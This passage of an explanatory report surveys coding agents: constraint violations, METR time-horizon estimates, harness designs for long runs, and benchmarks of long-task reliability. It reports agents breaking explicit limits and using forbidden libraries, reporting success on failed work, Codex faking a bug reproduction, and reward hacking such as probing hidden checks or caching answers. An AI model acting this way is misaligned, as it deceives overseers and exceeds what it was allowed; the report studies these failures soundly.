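| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 3.9% |

In the larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied other features such as the style of the request, the difference was only 2.6 to 3.1 percentage points for the two models compared and could have been due to chance. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, so they probably exaggerate the benefit.

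Agents also ignore clear instructions. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes in which developers objected. Stating a limit therefore isn't enough to enforce it, though the figure doesn't measure how often agents break constraints overall.

The evidence on confirmation is weaker. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared systems, but they ran every test without confirmation. *Overeager Coding Agents* attributes OpenHands's low rates to its stopping to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the other products, so doing less work doesn't explain those rates. But the products differ in many other ways, and OpenHands did worst in SNARE.

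Confirmation also depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and found that they work better when the scope of the user's authorisation is explicit.

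None of these studies measured whether narrower permissions reduce violations. Such limits should prevent some of the worst, since an agent can't delete a live database it can't access. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring. Access limits also can't prevent every wrong guess, such as when an agent that may delete any temporary branch deletes a colleague's.

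## How long a task can agents finish, and what does that figure mean?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the usual measure of how long a task an agent can finish. It is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They apply to self-contained tasks that can be checked automatically, and agents do considerably worse on ordinary work.

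### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used until the autumn of 2026. The method starts with 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's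 estimate.

Next, METR tries the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks to choose a harness for it. The agent then attempts each of the main tasks six times, working alone within a limit on time and tokens. If a run looks like reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing what the task was meant to require, reviewers examine it and correct the score if needed.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

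log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the chance the agent completes it, and log is the natural logarithm. The number β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles, and α sets the agent's overall level. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so these groups don't dominate the result.

The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is t = 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(ln 4 / β).

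### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours (both invented). Three hours is two halvings from 12, so the slope β is ln 4 / 2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The odds of success then double each time the task length halves, and the formula simplifies to p = 12 / (12 + t), with t in hours.

| Time the task takes a human | Agent's chance of success |
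|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore fail a quarter of four-hour tasks, and someone who needed it to succeed 99% of the time could only give it tasks of up to about seven minutes. The gap between its 50% and 75% horizons is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

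The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who know which tasks suit an agent can therefore get a much higher success rate than the average.

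### Task difficulty, not running time

The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent runs or its turns last. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

An agent can also run for a long time without doing what METR would call a long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because the problems are independent and could be split among many agents. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

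The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time. The figures also apply mainly to software. METR found similar growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves were longer or shorter, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

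### The estimates up to May 2026

The first five estimates in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the set of 228 tasks in January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
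| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In the newer data, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 (about sevenfold growth a year) and every 89 days from 2024 (about 17-fold). Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the period chosen.

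The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new set. The new set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which makes the growth between them look faster.

The harness had a smaller effect. When METR moved its tests to different evaluation software and reran five models on the older tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in scores, and both did slightly better with the old software.

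Progress was faster than Cotra had expected. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her central estimate within weeks, though she doesn't take the exact figure literally.

### Why values above 16 hours were unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about as often as it completes them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

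A few tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. Using the slope from the worked example, if an agent completes 80% of its eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 32 hours. At 90%, the horizon is 72 hours, and at 95% it is 152 hours. With 31 long tasks, the difference between 80% and 90% is only about three tasks. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, but these add little information about an agent that completes nearly all of them.

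### What holds up under reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for an agent by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises roughly as METR's formula assumes. Extending an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

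Their curve predicted results left out of the fit better than the straight line did. The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for older models, since newer ones have horizons well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The human times are another source of error, because METR's calculation treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

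The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, leaving the growth between models unchanged. An error that affects only the harder tasks would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR assigned stronger professionals to those tasks, the recorded times for them would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

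### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR released a larger evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The time horizon is still based on comparing agents with people on the same tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the new task set includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

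*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year. A 40-hour week is more than three times Opus 4.6's estimate and at the upper end of Cotra's forecast. The tasks have changed, though, so the actual rise from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra may be somewhat larger or smaller.

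Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

There are also signs of progress in designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, unless a model can clear the bar without producing a useful evaluation. Faisal's harsher summary is that no model cleared the bar on this kind of work.

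Training is a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. METR's earlier tasks all had automatic checks, so they were the kind of work where training improves models most. Even among these tasks, agents did worse on the messier ones, and their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

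Progress on judgement is also harder to track. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks with no clear way to check the result.

### What METR saw in the Mythos models

METR also tests some models before their release. For its June evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests.

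But Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR doesn't report how often either problem occurred. The misreadings resemble the neglected requirements that Zhao and colleagues found behind many failed runs of older models. Poor choices about what to measure would not show up on a task whose instructions already define success.

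The 38 tasks were too easy to show the limit of what Mythos 5 could do. Even so, METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks.

METR's later evaluations relied less on its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. In one, Sunlight, an agent must do open-ended research and write a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) also had ten business days to test Opus 5.5, and used five tasks.

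METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

This conclusion is less informative about long tasks than a horizon estimate would be, because it is based largely on one test and the developer's own account. Anthropic was also able to review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final texts.

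### Tests on real work

Even the strongest public models fall short on some real jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

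The result is consistent with METR's findings on judgement, since Epoch's staff study trends in AI, and such work often can't be checked automatically. It is also compatible with a horizon of a work week, because an agent can complete half of a set of well-specified tasks and still fall below an employer's standard on less tidy ones. A draft that misses the standard may still save time, even if an employee has to correct it.

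AI companies' own data show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

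Those ratios probably overstate how much worse the agents are at real work. Naam compared the companies' data with METR horizons that he estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch index, not with horizons METR had measured for those models, and the estimation adds error. The human times may not be comparable either. If a job takes a newcomer ten hours and an experienced employee two, METR would count it as a ten-hour task, but a company might count it as a two-hour task.

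Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Differences in how people's time is counted can't easily explain the slower growth, because a constant difference would change the horizon's length but not its growth rate. However, four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

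## How are agents kept working for hours or days?

Developers keep coding agents working for hours or days mainly by changing the harness. The harness can shorten the context, keep a record of progress in files, give parts of the work to other agents, and restart the model when it stops. Newer models need less of this help.

### Why a plain loop ends early

The basic loop ends as soon as the model returns a message without a tool call, so even a progress report hands control back to the user. Wilson Lin of Cursor describes this problem in *Towards self-driving codebases*. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a web browser engine, he had to keep prompting it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complex details, and often reported success when it was far from finished.

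Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, gives several reasons for such failures, based on his work at Anthropic. Models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. Some also start wrapping up when they think they are near its limit, which developers call "context anxiety". Agents asked to assess their own work usually praise it, even when it is plainly mediocre, so they are poor judges of whether they have finished.

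### Shortening the context

Compaction lets a run continue past the limit of the context window, and OpenAI's Codex repeats it automatically as often as a long task requires. Another method, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, removes the text of old tool results but keeps a record of the calls. The agent can reread a file if it needs the contents again.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five strategies while keeping the rest of the harness the same.

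| Strategy | What happens as the window fills |
|---|---|
| None | the run ends with an error |
| Clearing | short notes replace old tool results |
| Clearing with recall | the same, but the model can fetch the originals with a tool |
| Summarising | a running summary replaces older messages |
| Combined | the harness clears results at 60% of the usable window and summarises at 85%, with recall available |

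The researchers tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with a limit of 300 steps per task. The table shows how much higher the solve rate was, on average, with the four active strategies than with none.

| Window size in tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, percentage points | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
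| Terminal-Bench, percentage points | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain comes from runs that would otherwise have crashed. Without any strategy, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. None overflowed with any of the four active strategies. The four had similar solve rates, but the combined strategy was usually the cheapest because clearing old results often made a summary unnecessary.

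The strategies made runs longer but hardly changed how the agents worked. With the smallest window and no strategy, the median SWE-bench run ended after 20 to 30 steps, depending on the model, usually while the agent was still looking for the code to change. With a strategy, the median was about 50 to 180 steps. The agents searched, fixed and checked in much the same order and proportions, but the longer runs let them get as far as checking. With the largest window, the differences in run length mostly disappeared.

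These tasks are small compared with a day's work. A run of many hours can fill even a large context window several times, so it is probably more like the 32,000-token runs than the 128,000-token ones.

The models rarely used the recall tool, and it did not improve their results. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, they never called it. A written plan that the harness included in the prompt at every step was more useful. It raised the smallest model's solve rate on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30% and lowered solve rates by two percentage points or less. Saved information may therefore help more when the harness includes it in the prompt than when the model has to look it up.

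### Fresh sessions and progress files

A harness can also end a session and start a new one with an empty context. The new session has no memory of the earlier work, so it depends on what the previous one wrote down. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a method that works roughly as follows:

1. An initializer agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a Git repository and a script that sets up the project.
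2. A coding agent starts in a new session and reads the progress file.
3. It works on one feature and leaves an updated record.
4. The harness starts the next session, and the cycle continues.

The feature list gives the agents a fixed definition of "finished", which makes them less likely to stop after a promising start. Two Anthropic employees said in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that the company stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

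Compaction keeps the same conversation going, so a model that tends to wrap up early may still do so. A fresh session avoids this, but it takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent has to rediscover anything missing from the record.

### Subagents and judges

Subagents keep the details of their work out of the main agent's context. In June 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick described in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, how he had asked Claude Fable 5 for an interactive map of travel times from various cities. Claude started subagents to collect data on more than 2,200 flights, rail timetables and road speeds, and began writing code while they worked. When Mollick asked for better data on remote places, it set up groups of agents that tested each other's findings.

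A separate agent can also judge the work. Rajasekaran found that a judge built on the same kind of model is still too generous, but that making it sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

### Restarting the agent automatically

The simplest remedy for early stopping is a short script that restarts the agent with the same instructions whenever it stops. Developers call this a "Ralph loop". Claude Code and Codex now have a built-in version, the /goal command. Codex introduced it on 30 April 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*). The user gives a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and the agent keeps working towards it.

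In Claude Code, a small, separate model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the user's condition for finishing is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't met yet, the harness starts another turn and gives the agent the reason. Anthropic warns that this model can't run commands or read files, so it can only judge what appears in the conversation. It could therefore accept a false report of success. The harness ends the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, and the user can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns".

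In Codex, the model that does the work also decides when the goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the harness instructs the model to check the goal against evidence, such as test results, before marking it complete. If the run reaches its budget first, Codex summarises its progress and stops.

Claude Code can also start jobs on a schedule, such as nightly tests, without an open session. In a goal-driven session, if a background command or subagent has held up the work for 30 minutes, the harness prompts Claude to check whether it is stuck.

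### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran combined several of these remedies to build complete applications from a short request. His harness had three agents:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator wrote the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and scored its depth, functionality, design and code. If any score was too low, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

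Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on how to test the result. One sprint had 27 criteria, mostly for a single editing screen.

| Application | Model and harness | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of simple video games | Opus 4.5, one agent | 20 minutes | $9 | looked right, but games did not respond to the controls |
| Maker of simple video games | Opus 4.5, three agents | 6 hours | $200 | playable games with some faults |
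| Music production program | Opus 4.6, simplified harness | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | the main parts worked, but far below professional standard |

The three-agent version of the game maker was clearly better, but each version was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The three-agent run also cost 22 times as much and had a far more ambitious plan, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having separate roles.

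Rajasekaran wrote a one-sentence request for each application and describes no intervention during the runs. Most of the human work came earlier, in correcting the evaluator. At first, it found real faults but then rated them unimportant and approved the work. He had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable to him.

Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary.

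| Part of the harness | What changed |
|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | Sonnet 4.5 needed them. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped wrapping up early, so one session with compaction was enough. |
| Sprints | Opus 4.5 needed them. Opus 4.6 built coherently for over two hours without them. |
| Evaluation after every sprint | With Opus 4.6, the evaluator checked only complete builds. It added nothing on tasks the model already did reliably. |
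| Planner | Still useful with Opus 4.6, which built fewer features without it. |

The evaluator still found important gaps in the music program, such as a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing. The evaluator's three rounds of checks made up only about 8% of the cost, compared with 91% for building.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini used 16 agents running Opus 4.6 for a much larger project. In February 2026, he reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they had written a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and just under $20,000.

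Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, the agent added a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate.

The two weeks were therefore made up of many separate sessions rather than one long run. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. Sessions also cost about $10 on average, close to TraceLab's mean of $9.70 for everyday use.

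The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner considered it closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler.

It also has clear limits:

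- It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which produce the final program, still had bugs.
- It can't compile every project, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations switched off.

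Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but wasn't fully successful, because new features and fixes often broke existing ones.

The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini did a lot of work to support them. Before and during the project, he collected test suites, wrote checks and watched for recurring mistakes. He kept the test output short to save space in the context window. He also added a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours testing instead of making progress. Near the end, he added stricter automatic checks to stop changes from breaking existing features.

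When the agents began to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini's most important change was a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If Linux then failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of those files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

### Cursor's browser

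Cursor had more trouble coordinating its agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a first design in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks in one shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, and they often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini reports no such trouble with his task files, perhaps because each task had its own file and agents didn't have to wait for each other.

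In Cursor's final design, planners divide up the project but write no code, and they can hand parts to other planners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the project and reports back, including any concerns. An earlier version had a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue, but Lin removed it to keep the system simple.

The system worked on a web browser for about a week. It made 10 million tool calls, about 23 times as many as in the original TraceLab collection, and wrote over a million lines of code. At first, Cursor required every saved change to be free of errors, so a single typo could stop progress while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor then decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors.

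The result was an impressive but unfinished browser. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) noted that the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly but got the buttons wrong.

Nobody intervened once the system had started, but Lin's team rewrote the instructions between runs. Lin blames the instructions for an early version of the browser whose architecture could not be extended into a full browser. Agents also used outside code libraries although they were meant to build the browser from scratch, so the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use.

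### Single runs of nine hours or more

Claude Fable 5 worked for nine and a half hours on Mollick's most ambitious project, software that helps researchers compare how people and AI models categorise messy data. He had the model write a 19-page design document and then carry it out, and he describes no intervention while it worked. Afterwards he spent about an hour on the result and had the model correct several errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for. He expected a software engineer to find more bugs.

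*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, February 2026) reports an uninterrupted run of about 25 hours at OpenAI, in which GPT-5.3-Codex used about 13 million tokens and wrote 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. Choi had prepared four files for the run. One set out the requirements, and another divided the work into milestones, each with its own checks. A third told the agent to fix any failed check before moving on, and a fourth recorded the agent's progress and decisions. The finished tool worked but was not ready for real use.

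Other long runs also began with a clear target. In December 2025, an OpenAI engineer had Codex rewrite a tool in another programming language, aiming for complete compatibility with the original. Codex ran for about 12 hours, kept a plan file and used a "watchdog" agent to hold the work to the requirements. The developer jhneves describes an uninterrupted run of 42 hours and 17 minutes in *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*. The run reorganised the code of an application that already had strong tests and a detailed plan.

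Cursor's long-running agent proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can lead to a completely wrong result. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, from February 2026, lists runs of 25, 30 and 36 hours and quotes a customer whose 52-hour run produced 151,000 lines of code. Cursor says developers accepted this agent's changes about as often as those from its other agents, even though the changes were much larger.

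These examples show that an agent can work for a day or more without help, usually after someone has prepared a detailed plan and a way to check the work. They are selected successes, mostly from companies that sell the agents or from their customers, so we can't tell from them how often long runs fail.

Running time alone is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a test with a one-line prompt to build a rocket in a flight simulator and land it on the moon. Claude Opus kept trying for 12 to 16 hours. It would launch a rocket, run out of fuel in orbit, and add more fuel.

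## Does the work stay sound over a long run?

An agent that works for hours can write more code than anyone will read. This raises the separate questions of whether the code passes its tests, whether the agent passed them honestly, and whether anyone can still build on the code. On the hardest current benchmarks, agents fail most long tasks and often report success anyway.

### How often long tasks pass their tests

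In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. The agents had two to ten hours per project and did not know the limit. On most projects they could run some visible checks, but stricter hidden checks decided the result. For most of the projects that copied an existing product, a second agent also tried out the software in a browser.

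The study tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 26% of its runs, according to the software company ZenML.

Runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, nearly all of them earlier context that the harness resent. Runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each project by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Agents also got stuck repeating themselves, in one case making the same tool call 877 times in a row.

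Scores are much higher in a later extension by Mercor (2026), at 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65% for Opus 4.8. But the extension used 12 other projects and a different measure, the mean pass rate, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much agents have improved.

Real projects also rarely end after one request. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects. Each project is a series of 5 to 15 requests, and the agent has two to four hours for each one. After the first request, the agent starts from the code it left behind. In one project, it builds an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it one version at a time to 5.5. A project counts as solved only if the agent passes the checks for every request. The table shows six of the nine models.

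| Model | Requests passed | Whole projects solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% |

Opus 5.5's successes cluster, so it solves many more projects than it would if each request had an independent 56.8% chance of passing. In that case, it would solve only about 1% of projects with eight requests (0.568⁸). Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Faults may carry over from one request to the next, or some projects may be harder throughout. Starting each request from correct code would distinguish between these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that test to future work.

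Many runs fail early, so length is not the only problem. The share of Opus 5.5's runs still free of failures was 54.7% in the first fifth of a project and 19.2% in the last fifth. In projects that start from scratch, the first request alone can require a complete working system of tens of thousands of lines.

### Failures that nobody notices

The software trainer Gorman (2026) argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that long runs look successful because their failures go unseen. In what he calls "silent failing", an agent fails at part of the work, reports success and carries on, so later work builds on the error. He adds that nobody has produced corroborated evidence of reliable long runs, and doubts that anyone will with this kind of technology.

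Data from Zeng and colleagues support much of this. In a sample of the agents' final reports, they found a pattern among failed requests.

| What the agent reported | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| The work is complete, with no problem named | 52% |
| Specific checks fail or features are missing | 26% |
| Time is running out | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Agents seldom ran out of time. For six of the nine models, the median failed request had 77 to 93 minutes left.

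When an agent reported complete work without naming a problem, it had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. Such a report is therefore weak evidence of success on average, but how weak depends on the model. Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the time when it gave one, compared with 43% overall, while the rate for Grok 4.7 was only slightly lower, at 82% compared with 86%.

Many of these agents tested their work against their own understanding of the task. If an agent misreads a specification and bases its tests on the same misreading, the tests pass even though the code is wrong. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace. Agents more often used an independent check in successful runs. On a project about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 found and built an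 established test suite, then fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon compared its work with only one existing program.

Gorman goes too far when he says that the long experiments at Anthropic and Cursor produced a C compiler and a browser "that didn't work". Carlini's compiler can build a working Linux, and he published its faults himself. Opus 5.5 also completed some of the Multi-step SWE projects under strict hidden checks, so sound long runs occur. But a solve rate of 18.5% is far from reliable, which is Gorman's main point.

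An agent can also fabricate evidence that its work is right. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

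Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considers the exercise a huge time saver. The case shows that a demonstration prepared by the agent can be as unreliable as its written report, but one case involving an older model can't establish how common such fabrication is.

### Passing without doing the work

Reward hacking is harder to catch than an ordinary failure because the result may pass its tests. While building Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checks to find weaknesses. In one attack, on a task to speed up encryption code, the program stored its answers and reused them when an input was repeated. This appeared to make the code 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, which did not cheat. The final version of the task changes the input on every timed call.

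Desai and colleagues used a language model to help examine all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for cheating. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards a hack, such as probing the hidden checks or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences stopped the bypasses, and none of these 132 runs passed. Both rates are lower bounds, because the audit would miss cheating that leaves no trace.

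The rates varied by model. Submitted work contained a bypass in 26.0% of GPT-5.5's runs, 22.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The harness mattered too. In a sample of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in the open-source harness Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

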